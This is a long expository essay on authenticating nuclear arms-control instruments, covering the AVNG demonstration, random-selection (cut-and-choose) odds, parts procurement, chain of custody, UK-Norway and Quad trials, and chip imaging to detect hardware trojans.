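Like the Los Alamos instrument, the AVNG had a secure mode that showed only the lights and an open mode that also put the full measurements on an external display. Open mode worked only with a canister with special grooves cut into its sides, which marked the contents as unclassified. The monitoring party could use open mode to check the spectrum and the calculations behind the lights.

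Open mode would expose a detector with a permanent fault, or one that always added a fixed amount to the mass. On its own, it would miss a switch that allowed correct results in open mode but produced false ones in secure mode. Geelhood and colleagues therefore insist that the system have no way of sensing which mode it is in. They also warn that a host-supplied monitor could display false results from a prepared script.

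The Russian designers met the first requirement in part by using two computers. According to *AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010), only the control computer received signals from the door switches and the sensor that detected the grooves. Data could travel only from the measurement computer to the control computer. If the wiring matched the design, a switch in the measurement computer could not get the mode from the control computer.

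A rigged computer might have been able to tell the test sources from a weapon by their chemical form. The plutonium in the test sources was oxide, whereas a weapon pit is metal. Bukharin notes that every oxide sample measured up to then had emitted 870.7 keV gamma rays, which metal samples do not, and the Los Alamos instrument used this to test for oxide. A rigged computer could look for the same peak and inflate the mass only when the peak was absent, so the test sources would always give unaltered results.

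The control computer would have been an even better place for a switch, because it needed the mode information to operate. If the results passed through it to the lights, as the one-way link suggests, it could have changed a red light to green after a correct measurement. Separating the two computers would not have prevented this.

The demonstration included one direct test of the modes. The Russian operators measured a 1-kilogram source with an isotope ratio of 0.25 in open mode, then filled in the grooves on its canister, removed the external monitor, closed the doors and measured it again in secure mode. The correct result was green for plutonium and red for both mass and ratio. *AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) reports that every measurement produced the correct lights. This counts against a switch that turned the lights green whenever the AVNG was in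 secure mode, but it does not rule out one that also needed a private signal.

### Four plutonium sources and an imitation

Russia made four plutonium sources to test the AVNG. Over the three days, the operators measured three of them and an "imitator" that emitted neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium.

| Item | Correct lights | Measurements in June 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kg, ratio 0.07 | Plutonium green, ratio green, mass red | Open mode, twice |
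| 3.5 kg, ratio 0.07 | All green | Open mode, once |
| 1 kg, ratio 0.25 | Plutonium green, ratio red, mass red | Open mode twice, secure mode once |
| 2 kg, ratio 0.10 | On the limit for both ratio and mass | None reported |
| Imitator | Plutonium red | Open mode, once |

The set was well chosen for catching crude fraud. A detector that responded to any strong source of neutrons would have failed on the imitator, and one that ignored the isotopes would have failed on the source with a ratio of 0.25. But none of these items could expose a switch triggered by metal or by a signal from the operator. Kondratov and colleagues list no measurement of the 2-kilogram source, so the demonstration revealed little about how the AVNG behaved near its limits. A host could exploit a small bias there, for example to pass canisters with 1.9 kilograms.

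The monitor also had to trust the sources. The Mayak complex made them, and a Russian institute measured their gamma rays, neutrons and heat. American experts received the data and confirmed that they matched the Russian certificates. A seal on each canister then helped to show that nobody had changed the contents before the demonstration. According to Thron and colleagues, these steps increased confidence in the sources and would have made a careless substitution risky. They protected less well against the Russian state, which could have labelled a 1-kilogram source as 2 kilograms and built a detector that reported double the true mass. The reading would then have matched the label in every test, although the Russians would also have had to falsify the heat and neutron data.

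Each session began with readings of a calibration source and an empty canister. If the background radiation was too high or the calibration readings were wrong, the control computer would not allow a measurement. This check would expose a drifting detector or a neutron source hidden nearby to inflate the measured mass, but it would miss a source brought in afterward.

Thron and colleagues also list the random order of measurements as a safeguard, but the American observers made only a few choices. They once picked the plutonium source to measure next, and once asked the operators to run the calibration with the empty canister. That calibration failed, as it should have. These choices would have exposed a display that followed a fixed script, or a switch set to act on, say, the fourth measurement, though a script would still have had a one in four chance of matching the observers' choice of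 source if all four were on offer. The operators also learned of each choice before they loaded the canister, so they had time to send a signal suited to it.

### What the American observers could examine

The AVNG and the plutonium were in a secure area, and the observers sat in a conference room elsewhere on the site with a telephone. The operators made the measurements in the mornings while a video camera ran continuously. In the afternoons the observers watched the recording and asked Russian experts questions. They received copies of the recordings later, after the Russians had reviewed them.

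Much of the procedure was therefore meant to check that the video was genuine. Each morning the observers handed over an object that the Russians could not have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in the recording. They also telephoned requests to "smile and wave at the camera" and noted the time. These steps made it hard to pass off an old recording as that day's measurements, but they revealed nothing about the chips inside the AVNG.

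The observers knew the design well. American specialists had helped to write the specifications and had discussed the parts and test results with the Russians over several years. Thron and colleagues write that they recognised all the components in the video. The custom electronics consisted of standard modules, each with one clear function, so an unexpected module or cable might have stood out, but altering a few gates inside a module would not have changed its appearance.

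White mentions that the AVNG ran eCos, a simple operating system with public source code, and that Russia had certified the instrument for use at its facility. Public source code makes a switch harder to hide only if the monitor can confirm that the machine is running that same code. None of the published accounts describes the American observers making that check at the demonstration.

In the last afternoon's recording, the operators opened a door in secure mode, opened the neutron counter during a measurement, pressed the emergency stop and cut the power. The AVNG shut down each time. These tests mattered mainly to the host, because the system had to erase any secret data before someone could reach it. The designers also kept measurement data out of any memory that would survive a power cut. An AVNG built to that design could not carry a saved plutonium spectrum from one session to the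 next, but the monitor also had no record to examine later.

The builders were fairly modest about the result. Thron and colleagues, who included scientists from Sarov and two American laboratories, concluded that authenticating such a system would not generally produce "an absolute level of confidence", and that the parties would have to rely on many partial measures. Luke, of one of the American laboratories, said that joint measurements of plutonium standards gave the monitor some confidence but were "not the ideal solution". He thought the project had taken much too long and suffered from staff turnover, even with two meetings a year in the early stages and monthly conference calls. But he also saw it as evidence that adversaries could design a measurement system together.

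That last claim seems right, but whether the Americans had grounds to trust the finished machine is a separate question. They had good evidence that the AVNG could measure plutonium correctly, but much less evidence that it would do so if Russia wanted a different result. Thron and colleagues suggested that the modular electronics would make it easier to select parts at random for examination, but they describe no such examination in their account of the demonstration.

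## Choosing devices at random and taking some apart

Duncan MacArthur and Jonathan Thron of Los Alamos, who had written about the AVNG, later helped design a procedure based on random selection. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) starts from the conflict over which party is last alone with the device, or "Who gets it last?", as MacArthur and colleagues put it in the slides for their talk.

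Their answer is to make several identical copies. Each party then gets its last private look, but at a different copy.

### The six steps

The procedure runs as follows:

1. The two parties design the instrument together and cooperate as far as they can in building and testing it.
2. The host examines several finished copies in private and certifies them.
3. The monitor picks one copy at random for the inspection and one or more others to take home. Both parties seal the rest as spares.
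4. The monitor examines the copies it took home by any method it likes.
5. The parties test the chosen copy together at the host's site.
6. They use it to measure the host's weapons or material.

The host was the last party alone with the copy that measures the weapon, so the host's certification of it still holds. The monitor was never alone with that copy, but it can take an identical one apart. If the host rigged any copies in step 2, it did so without knowing which ones the monitor would take home. The monitor must choose after the host's private examination, because otherwise the host could rig the copy that will measure the weapon and leave the others unaltered.

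The monitor may not finish examining its copies until after the inspection, and could discover months later that the readings it had accepted were worthless. The risk of being found out may still deter a host from tampering, but a monitor that wants protection during the inspection has to dismantle its copies beforehand.

Step 5 is weaker than it looks because a good test would use a plutonium source that the host could not identify in advance, but the sources weigh several kilograms and have to stay in the host's facility. MacArthur and colleagues find it "difficult to conceive of" a way to put one in the detector without the host knowing which one it is. They suggest a generator that feeds artificial pulses into the electronics, which would test everything except the detectors. They add that nobody had studied this in detail.

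### What joint design can settle

MacArthur (2011), in *Joint Development*, says that parties can collaborate well on designing the instrument, which is mostly done through discussion and on paper, but that true collaboration on manufacture is difficult. If one party builds the instrument, the other can watch, receive an identical one, build its own from the same plans, or pick at random from a collection of parts.

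The host and the monitor want much the same design. Both benefit from simple, separate modules and complete documentation, and neither wants the other to install a "black box" it cannot understand. The host cares more about what happens to secret data when something breaks, and the monitor cares more about seals, because the instrument sits in the host's building.

Joint development also teaches the monitor's engineers how the machine should behave. After months of tracking down a fault with the other side's engineers, they are more likely to recognise an odd reading. But MacArthur distinguishes "Could it work?" from "Is it working?" and says that joint development addresses only the first question. He also warns of a "false sense of security". Two teams can agree on every line of a circuit diagram and then fit a purchased chip that contains a hardware trojan, built from gates neither team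 drew.

For the Los Alamos procedure, MacArthur and colleagues assume that both governments are committed to the agreement, and they place the case where one is not beyond the scope of their paper. That assumption is reasonable for the design phase, since nobody can design an instrument with a partner who wants the project to fail. It makes less sense for the later steps, because a host that intends to keep its treaty promises has no reason to rig a detector. Steps 3 and 4 are useful mainly against a host that only pretends to be committed.

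### Cut and choose

The idea is much older than the 2012 paper. *Nuclear Command and Control* classifies the proposals to dismantle some of the seismic-station devices as "cut and choose" protocols, named after the rule for sharing a cake in which one child cuts and the other chooses. Not knowing which piece will be left encourages the first child to cut evenly. In the same way, a builder who doesn't know which device the other side will dismantle has a good reason to build them all honestly.

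Cut-and-choose fails if the same party supplies the devices and chooses among them. This was roughly the arrangement the host faced under START, the 1991 treaty that preceded New START. The Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment* gave the host one specimen and let the monitor's inspectors choose from a few working sets, a pattern New START later kept. The inspectors' choice gave the monitor some protection against tampering in storage, but it gave the host none. A monitor that wanted the equipment to leak secrets could have delivered an unmodified specimen and rigged the working sets, which the host was not allowed to damage.

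Later proposals for measuring warheads give the choice to the party that did not supply the equipment. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), the host makes a set of neutron detectors and records each one's efficiency. The inspector picks some for use and can take the others home to check the recorded values. In Engel and Danagoulian's *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019), the inspector supplies the instruments, and the host may take apart all but two of them.

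*Authentication Procedures* (Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues, 2001), from a US government working group, describes selection in more general terms and lists two uses for it. The monitor can choose which parts go into the working equipment, and which go into secure storage or to a laboratory. A monitor that only chooses parts for the working equipment gains almost nothing against a determined host, which can rig every part.

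### The odds with ten detectors

Suppose the host supplies *N* devices and has secretly altered *k* of them. The monitor picks one at random to use and *n* others to destroy, and its inspection never misses an alteration. The host succeeds if the device in use is altered and none of the destroyed devices is.

The chance that an altered device goes into use is *k*/*N*. If that happens, *N* − 1 devices remain, of which *N* − *k* are honest, and the monitor must draw all *n* of its samples from the honest ones. The host's chance of success is therefore

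P = (k/N) × C(N−k, n) / C(N−1, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

If the host alters more devices, one is more likely to go into use, but the monitor is also more likely to cut one open. With ten devices and one destroyed, the host does best by altering five. Its chance of getting an altered device into use without the monitor cutting one open is then 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28 percent. With four destroyed, it does best by altering two, and its chance falls to 2/10 × 70/126, or about 11 percent.

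| Devices destroyed, out of 10 | Host's best number to alter | Host succeeds | Monitor finds an altered device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 28% | 50% |
| 2 | 3 | 17.5% | 53% |
| 3 | 2 | 13% | 53% |
| 4 | 2 | 11% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 9 | 1 | 10% | 90% |

With ten devices, the host's chance of success never falls below 10 percent, even if the monitor destroys every device except the one in use, because a host that alters a single device succeeds whenever the monitor selects that device for use. Destroying more devices does make the monitor more likely to catch the host when the attempt fails. To reduce the host's chance below 10 percent, the parties have to build more copies. With 100 devices and ten destroyed, the host's best chance is about 3.7 percent, compared with 28 percent when the monitor destroys one device out of ten.

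Whether 11 percent is low enough depends on how much the host fears exposure. A host that alters two devices out of ten is caught two times in three when the monitor destroys four. If the host tried this at three sites, each with a new batch of ten, it would escape detection at all three about once in 27 attempts and succeed at all three about once in 729.

Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) give a more favourable figure in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, a paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. They adopt Engel and Danagoulian's arrangement, in which the monitor supplies *N* copies, the host destroys all but two, and the parties use those two interchangeably. They put the chance of an undetected substitution at 2/[*N*(*N* − 1)], or 2.2 percent for ten copies.

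That is the chance that two particular copies both survive, so it applies only if the monitor needs to alter both. If the monitor alters one copy, the chance that this copy survives is 2/*N*, or 20 percent for ten copies. One copy may well be enough, because the host mainly worries that equipment supplied by the monitor will leak secrets, and a single altered instrument can do that as soon as it measures a weapon. Reducing the risk from one altered copy to 2.2 percent would take 90 copies.

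### When the inspection can miss a trojan

All these figures assume that anyone who dismantles an altered device will recognise the alteration. Suppose instead that the inspector finds it with probability *d*. If the host alters every device, an altered one is sure to go into use, and the host succeeds if the inspector misses the alteration in all *n* samples:

P = (1 − d)^n

With four samples and *d* = 0.5, this gives 0.5^4, or about 6 percent. The host could raise its chance to about 18 percent by altering only four of the ten devices. With *d* = 0.1, the host's best plan is to alter all of them, which succeeds 0.9^4, or 66 percent, of the time. To reduce that to 6 percent, the monitor would have to destroy 27 devices. If inspection found only one alteration in a hundred, the monitor would have to destroy 276.

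Even this overstates the monitor's chance of finding the trojan, because the formula treats each sample as an independent chance to detect it. Misses caused by haste or bad luck might be independent, but the trojan is the same in every copy, so a laboratory whose method cannot detect that kind of change will miss it every time. Suppose there is an even chance that the method always detects this trojan and an even chance that it never does. A host that puts the trojan in every device then escapes detection half the time, whether the monitor destroys four devices or 400.

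Random selection therefore makes an inspection more powerful but cannot replace it. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues at Los Alamos made much the same point in 2010 in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*. They rejected the common view that random selection is a panacea and wrote that it "changes the problem". The monitor gets more time and better access in its own laboratory, but still has to validate the hardware and software there.

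They were optimistic about that last part. They wrote that complete reverse engineering is possible with enough time and access, and that size had become a bigger concern than complexity because the monitor could take a small, complicated item home and study it. This is plausible for a circuit board made of ordinary components, but it seems wrong, or at least too hopeful, for a modern chip. Kowitt and colleagues write that current techniques cannot confirm the absence of undeclared logic among millions of transistors with features about 50 nanometres across. Being able to take a chip to a laboratory doesn't help much if the laboratory can't determine what is in it.

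They avoided such chips by building an information barrier from about 500 separate resistors, capacitors, transistors and similar parts, most of them common types that anyone can buy. An inspector can X-ray each part, cut it open or test it on a bench. Only 15 of the parts handle the raw detector signal, so the host can concentrate its search for leaks on those. The circuit counts neutrons that arrive within an agreed time window, and in a laboratory test it distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium. The drawback is that changing what it measures requires physically adjusting or replacing parts.

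This raises *d* a great deal for the circuit board, and sampling works well when *d* is high. Kowitt and colleagues leave the detector, high-voltage supply, cables and connection to the neutron generator for later work. They concede that someone could still substitute a part at the factory or during shipping. They set no requirements for where the parts should come from, and expect the treaty parties to negotiate them.

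### Blind buys and a single production lot

Much of Sandia's advice in 2007 concerned where parts come from. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007), a talk to a Norwegian study group, recommended "blind buys", which means buying hardware and software anonymously wherever possible. An adversary that does not know which chips will go into a treaty instrument cannot tamper with those chips alone. It would have to alter the whole product line, which would cost more and give other customers more chances to notice.

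Tolk included compilers, the programs that turn source code into instructions for a processor. A rigged compiler could give the finished software a hidden function that is not in the source code, much as rigged chip design software could add gates to a layout. Kouzes and colleagues had also suggested blind buys for commercial software, if its market was large enough.

An anonymous purchase reassures the buyer more than the other party. If the host buys the chips, the monitor has only the host's word that the seller didn't know the customer, and the host has then held the chips unsupervised. The monitor could instead name the shop and the model on the day, and people from both sides could collect the goods together. That would protect against tampering aimed at the treaty, but not against a maker that had altered every unit it sold.

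Tolk also advised buying enough microprocessors, memory chips and other critical parts at the start to supply the entire inspection regime, if possible from a single production lot. A single lot makes inspection simpler because manufacturers sometimes revise a chip without changing its name, so two chips from different years may differ for innocent reasons. If an inspector finds an extra block of circuitry in one chip but not in another from the same lot, there is good reason to be suspicious. Buying everything at the start also avoids having to buy more parts after it is publicly known which processor the treaty uses.

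The method is weak against tampering with the design or the masks before production, because every chip then contains the same trojan and comparing one with another will show no difference. In the formula, *k* then equals *N*, and the monitor depends entirely on *d*. Tolk's inspection procedure compares devices with a "golden copy", a reference copy bought through a trusted channel, but a copy from the same altered production run would contain the trojan too. Buying two lots from unrelated makers would force an attacker to corrupt both, but the inspector would have to learn two different chips.

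The two pieces of advice also conflict. One person can buy a few processors over the counter unnoticed, but an order for thousands of old-fashioned processors from a single lot is likely to attract attention. The parties would then have to store the stock safely for as long as the treaty lasted, possibly decades, and anyone who gained access to it could tamper with every future instrument at once.

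### Guarding the chosen copy

The odds apply only if the device the monitor picked is the one that measures the weapon. The parties therefore need a chain of custody, an unbroken record and physical protection showing that nobody altered or swapped a device between two points. MacArthur and colleagues divide this work between the host and the monitor. After certifying the instrument, the host must guard it until the inspection. The monitor must guard the chosen copy from selection until the inspection, and the copies it takes home until they reach its laboratory.

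If the host has a 20 percent chance of secretly swapping the chosen copy for a rigged one, it can leave all ten original copies unaltered. The monitor can destroy as many of them as it likes and will find nothing, and the host still succeeds 20 percent of the time. The host can also rig all ten copies, then swap the ones the monitor is taking home for unaltered ones on the way to the airport.

The 2012 Los Alamos paper calls custody inside the host's facility "extremely difficult" for the monitor, and in 2010 MacArthur and colleagues, also at Los Alamos, singled out large equipment kept far from the host country's border as a particular problem. Vavrek and colleagues are more pessimistic and assume that a host with the resources of a state can defeat most seals, locks and passwords without leaving a trace.

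If they are right, choosing a device weeks in advance gives little protection. The monitor would do better to choose in the room just before the measurement and keep the chosen copy in sight until the end. The inspectors could also carry the other samples home themselves instead of shipping them. Carrying them is practical for a laptop-sized device but less so for the AVNG, which surrounded a whole canister with neutron counters.

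### A monitor that plants the trojan

The Los Alamos procedure lets the monitor choose which copies to use in the inspection and which to take home. This makes sense if the host is cheating, but it helps a cheating monitor. Suppose that during the joint manufacture the monitor hides a leak in one of ten copies, and the host's examination misses it. The host cannot cut up the copies it certifies, because they have to work afterwards. The monitor knows which copy it altered, so it can always pick that one for the inspection, while claiming to choose at random, and take unaltered copies home.

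The remedy is to choose among ten copies of the device, numbered 0 to 9, by a draw that neither party controls. Each party could write down a number from 0 to 9 and reveal it at the same moment, and they would use the copy that matches the last digit of the sum. If the host writes 7 and the monitor writes 6, the sum is 13, and they use copy 3. A monitor that had altered one copy would have a one in ten chance of getting it into use. Before the draw, the host could also ask to pick some copies at random and inspect them destructively. Inspecting four would give the host a 40 percent chance of catching the monitor, if the inspection were perfect.

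A monitor could also plant a trojan in a sample and then claim to have found it. If it takes its samples home, opens them in private and announces that one contains a hidden switch, the host can reply that the monitor put it there, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. Dismantling the samples in front of both parties would prevent this, but would also show the host how the monitor looks for trojans. Kouzes and colleagues consider it a deterrent if the host does not know all the monitor's methods. To balance convincing evidence against methods the host cannot prepare for, the monitor could examine most samples in private and keep a few sealed for a joint examination in case of a dispute.

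### Used devices, spares and cost

Tolk rules out random selection after a system has measured a sensitive item, so the monitor can no longer take away an instrument that has measured a weapon. The host would fear that some trace of the measurement remained in the electronics, even if the designers had intended the instrument to lose all its data when powered off. The monitor therefore never gets to open the device it most needs to trust, and everything it knows about that device comes from the copies. Tolk concludes that such devices need the best seals available.

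Breakdowns increase the host's chance of success. In the example with ten copies, the parties use one, destroy four and keep five as spares. If the host altered a single copy, there is a 10 percent chance that it is the first one used, and a 60 percent chance that it is not among the four destroyed. If the parties eventually use all the spares, the host's chance of success over the life of the treaty is therefore 60 percent, and the host can speed up the process by deliberately breaking the working copy. To prevent this, the monitor would have to destroy more copies at the start, or bring in a fresh batch and repeat the whole selection whenever something broke. Kouzes and colleagues say that the monitor must authenticate a system again after any repair or upgrade, and that stored spares need agreed protection between visits.

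Every safeguard of this kind requires extra copies of the equipment, more guards or more trips. Kouzes and colleagues expect the cost of authentication to rise faster than the confidence it provides, and they expect that confidence never to be complete. Ten sets of the analogue circuit boards would be cheap, but ten complete plutonium detectors, each with its own germanium crystal and neutron counter, would not.

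In 2010, MacArthur and colleagues proposed to save money by building instruments from modules and selecting individual modules at random instead of whole instruments. Their example was a neutron counter made of six slabs, with a germanium detector underneath. The monitor could take home one slab instead of the whole counter. It would still have to sample every type of module, since a host could put its trojan in a type that nobody examined. The modules should also not be too small, because small ones are harder to keep track of and easier to swap unseen.

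When the six-step procedure appeared, it was still an open question how far to take random selection. MacArthur and colleagues acknowledged that random selection, "carried to extremes, can be cumbersome and expensive", that nobody had properly explored the trade-off between confidence and cost, and that the practicalities were "not well understood" even though people often used the term.

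## What trials with real equipment showed

When the Los Alamos six-step procedure appeared in 2012, Britain and Norway had already spent five years working together to find out whether a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them could build a detector that both would trust. Ten years later, Britain and Norway joined Sweden and the United States in a trial of an inspector's device inside an American nuclear weapons plant.

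### One design and two prototypes

The UK-Norway Initiative began in 2007. Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which makes the country's warheads, worked with four Norwegian research bodies, while VERTIC, a London non-governmental organisation, observed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars nuclear-armed states from helping others acquire nuclear weapons, so an information barrier that leaked a warhead's design to Norway would have put both countries in breach. The partners therefore kept all weapon information out of the project.

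*The United Kingdom – Norway Initiative* (2010) reports that the two sides agreed on a single design and each built a prototype from it. A germanium detector fed a battery-powered box of electronics, which turned on a green light if it found the declared material and a red light if it found none or too little. The box then erased the measurement.

To guard against tampering, the designers used standard commercial components and divided the electronics into modules. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to replace any module and then examine the one removed. After the measurement, they could examine every module except the one that processed the data. That module controlled which light came on, so it was the best place for a hardware trojan.

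Building two prototypes in two countries gave some protection against tampering by one team during assembly, because the other team's box would not contain the change. It gave less protection against tampering by the makers of the commercial parts, since both teams could have bought the same altered chip.

### Four green lights in June 2009

The partners took both prototypes to a mock dismantlement in Norway in June 2009. They swapped roles to reduce the risk of passing on weapon information. Norway played Torland, a nuclear-armed host with ten "Odin" bombs, and Britain played Luvania, a non-nuclear state whose inspectors came to watch Torland dismantle one of them.

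The bomb contained cobalt-60 in place of plutonium, and the engineers had written the software to recognise cobalt. This made the measurement much easier. Cobalt-60 emits two strong gamma rays at well-separated energies, whereas an instrument measuring plutonium's isotopic mix has to separate many overlapping peaks.

The dismantlement took several days. The inspectors used the information barrier on the sealed container at the start and after each stage, four times in all. They checked the other containers, which were supposed to be empty, with ordinary radiation detectors. The information barrier showed a green light every time, which was the correct result, but a device that always showed green would also have passed. Evidence that the prototypes could also show red has to come from the partners' earlier tests.

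In the exercise, Torland supplied all the equipment used inside the facility, and its staff took the measurements while the inspectors watched. Real inspectors would have had good reason to suspect that equipment. The participants carried out some safeguards and only simulated others.

| Safeguard | June 2009 exercise |
|---|---|
| Agreed test programme for both prototypes | Carried out beforehand |
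| Inspectors' own markings on the host's seals | Carried out |
| Search of inspectors with a metal detector | Carried out |
| Host's certification of the equipment | Assumed |
| Inspectors' authentication of the equipment | Assumed |
| Chain of custody for the equipment | Assumed |
| Surveillance cameras | Assumed |

The assumed steps include everything that might have revealed a trojan, and even some of the simpler steps caused problems. The inspectors put adhesive mixed with glitter on each seal so that they could photograph the random pattern and compare it later. The patterns worked well, but some seals peeled off painted walls, and the inspectors found the vehicles almost impossible to seal. Torland also had problems, because inspectors sometimes outnumbered its staff and so had a chance to take measurements without supervision.

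A shorter exercise in December 2010 put the countries in their natural roles, with Britain hosting Norwegian inspectors at an AWE site. Security rules stopped the hosts from explaining how the warhead container was built, so the inspectors could not judge whether a host could fool a detector placed next to the container, even one that had not been tampered with. They left without a suitable plan for using a detector.

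### From cobalt to plutonium

By 2015 the barrier could check in the laboratory whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 in a sample was above an agreed threshold, according to the UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015). In autumn 2012 the partners tested it at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, on samples of several hundred grams with a range of isotope ratios. Inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear safeguards authority, were present. The engineers then improved the analysis and tested it in 2014 on internationally recognised plutonium standards.

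The trial results were used to estimate how often the barrier would wrongly pass or fail a sample. These error rates also matter for detecting tampering. An inspector who sees a wrong light has to know how often an untampered instrument would show one, and a host could hide a small amount of cheating if the instrument's normal error rate were high.

*Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies* (Syed, Hustveit and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to used reactor fuel. All of this work helps to establish that the barrier can measure plutonium correctly, but it has little bearing on whether somebody could make it give a false result.

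Engineers wrote the same analysis software twice, in Ada and in assembly code, to find out which version would be easier to authenticate. Ada is fairly easy to read but needs a compiler, which the inspectors would also have to trust. Assembly code is tedious to read, but it corresponds closely to the processor's instructions and needs no compiler.

Running both versions on the same spectra would be a useful check, because a rigged compiler would affect only the Ada version. But if both ran on the same altered processor, a hardware trojan could change both results in the same way.

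After eight years, the partners still called the barrier a "research tool" and expected difficulties in using it for real inspections. They described authenticating equipment to both sides' satisfaction, and then keeping custody of it, as "elaborate and time-consuming processes". They also concluded that designers cannot work out all the tampering risks until they know the inspection procedure. This seems right, because a socket that is harmless while inspectors are watching the instrument becomes a risk if the procedure leaves the host alone with it overnight.

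### An inspector's device at Y-12

The four governments formed the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership in 2015. ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Touts Role in Multilateral Nonproliferation Program* (2017) reported on an early exercise, LETTERPRESS, at a former weapons base in England. Vavrek and colleagues date that exercise to 2020 and note that it focused more on verification than authentication.

The Data Authentication Demonstration of June 2022 dealt directly with the equipment. It took place at the Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee, which makes uranium parts for American warheads. The United States hosted and one of the other three countries provided the device, so this time the suspect equipment came from the monitor's side. The partners wanted to meet Y-12's certification requirements and see how doing so affected the inspectors' reasons for trusting the data.

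The device was a wired version of Sandia National Laboratories' Chain of Custody Item Monitor, an electronic seal that reports whether a container has stayed closed. The usual model sends its reports by radio. *Non-RF Chain of Custody Item Monitor (CoCIM) Development Report* (Sandia, 2017) describes two variants without a radio, one connected by cable and the other by short-range infrared. Without a radio, the device is easier for the host to check, because any deliberate radio signal from it is a sign of tampering.

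*CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) sets out three rules for the item monitor and similar sensors. The device must sign all its data at the source, number every message in sequence, and sit in an enclosure that destroys the secret signing key if anyone tampers with it. Once the host has released the data, inspectors can check the signatures for altered messages and the numbering for missing or repeated ones. These checks are useful only if nobody else has the key and the sensor itself has not been rigged to produce false data.

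The third rule makes certification difficult, whichever order of steps Y-12 followed. Opening the finished device to look for hidden parts destroys the key. If the host examines the device before the key exists, it could rig the key generator, as with the seismic stations, and later sign its own "container closed" messages. If the monitor closes the enclosure first, the host can examine the device only from the outside. The host could instead open identical copies, subject to the limits of random selection.

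Removing the radio also leaves the 1978 problem unsolved. Brotz's slides describe signatures made with a variant of the Digital Signature Algorithm, which, like ElGamal's scheme, uses random numbers that could carry hidden data. If a device rigged by the monitor signed one message a minute and hid ten bits in each signature, it could send 14,400 bits a day, roughly a page of text, through the cable the host had approved. The host could prevent this by contributing to the random numbers, as the Americans could have done with the silo units.

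The trial was also unusual in its choice of device. Y-12 received the seal from a foreign partner, but an American laboratory had designed it, so the host government could ask the designers how it worked. It would not have that help with a Russian device. The foreign partner had to rely on a seal designed in the host's country, which a suspicious monitor would probably have refused to do.

### Later work

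The Quad ran another exercise in 2024 at a disused facility at Sandia in New Mexico, which stood in for a site that makes and dismantles warheads. Norway's radiation and nuclear safety authority reported that about 40 people took part after several years of planning (DSA, 2024). The exercise added continuous monitoring to check that nobody was secretly producing or maintaining weapons there. This is a harder setting for the electronics than a visit of a few days, because the host has months alone with the sensors.

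Sandia has also proposed dividing the work on an information barrier differently. In *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, Brotz, Polack and colleagues (2024) split the barrier into a "red" side, which processes the secret measurement, and a "black" side, which passes on the result. The host builds the red hardware, and the inspectors write the program that runs on it. Each party supplies its own black side.

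The host gets hardware it has no reason to suspect of leaking, and the inspectors get a calculation they wrote themselves. But the calculation still runs on the host's chips, so a trojan in the red hardware could let the program finish correctly and then change the answer before outputting it. The trojan would have to recognise the answer, which would be difficult if the host had never seen the program. The host will want to read the program, though, to make sure it doesn't leak anything, so the inspectors would still need to take samples of the hardware apart.

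### What friendly states cannot test

Nobody in the UK-Norway exercises tried to cheat, although the United States had practised evasion in its own verification exercises in the 1960s. The British and Norwegian governments also had reasons to want the exercises to succeed. FIIA's *The Disarmament Laboratory* (2019) describes Britain's verification research as an important part of its disarmament diplomacy. When delegates from twelve non-nuclear states discussed the work in London in December 2011, some warned that a real inspection regime might be more hostile, according to the UK-Norway Initiative's workshop report, *The UK – Norway Initiative*.

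The 2009 teams noticed that they became friendlier over the week. Both came away highly confident that they had met their obligations, despite what the UK-Norway Initiative's 2010 report calls "obvious weaknesses" in the technology and procedures. Some of that confidence probably came from liking and believing the people on the other side. By 2015 the partners were warning that a party can mistake its trust in the other side for confidence in the inspection process. They argued that a good process should produce high confidence even between states that trust each other very little.

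In the slides *NWS and NNWS*, Høibråten (2011), a Norwegian participant, calls an information barrier "only as good as the level of trust placed in it". Governments' acceptance of the barrier's readings does depend on trust, but trust is a poor guide to whether the readings are correct, since a rigged barrier is most effective when everyone trusts it.

The Initiative studied trust with King's College London, in exercises for students from six countries, including Russia. The researchers controlled the technical information and the human factors, and recorded how the students' assessments changed. Reistad, in *Disarmament Verification*, counted eight exercises. The exercises may help explain why inspectors believe a host, but they were not designed to measure how often inspectors find an altered chip.

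Friendly states could measure how well an inspection finds trojans if one of them agreed to play the enemy. One team could prepare 20 modules, tossing a coin for each to decide whether to hide a trojan in it. The other team would examine the modules without knowing the results. Guessing would get all 20 right only about once in a million times, so a perfect score would be strong evidence that the inspection works against those trojans. It would be much weaker evidence that the inspection works against a trojan designed by a hostile state's chip engineers, who might know methods that neither team had thought to try.

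## Imaging chips to find hidden changes

In 2023 Puschner, Moos and colleagues in Germany and Belgium ran a contest of this kind with real chips, which they describe in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. One team made 40 changes to the designs of four chips, and another team looked for them with an electron microscope and found 37. This is one of the few public measurements of how often destructive inspection succeeds. Selecting chips at random for inspection is of little use if inspection often misses changes.

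### From a sealed package to a picture of every cell

A chip's transistors lie on the surface of a piece of silicon, beneath several layers of metal wiring. Asadi (2021), in *IC Reverse Engineering*, divides the examination of an unknown chip into five steps. The engineer first opens the package, for example with sulphuric or nitric acid. The engineer then strips the layers with plasma, an ion beam or liquid chemicals, and photographs each layer as it comes into view. The last two steps are labelling the wires and components in the photographs and working out the netlist.

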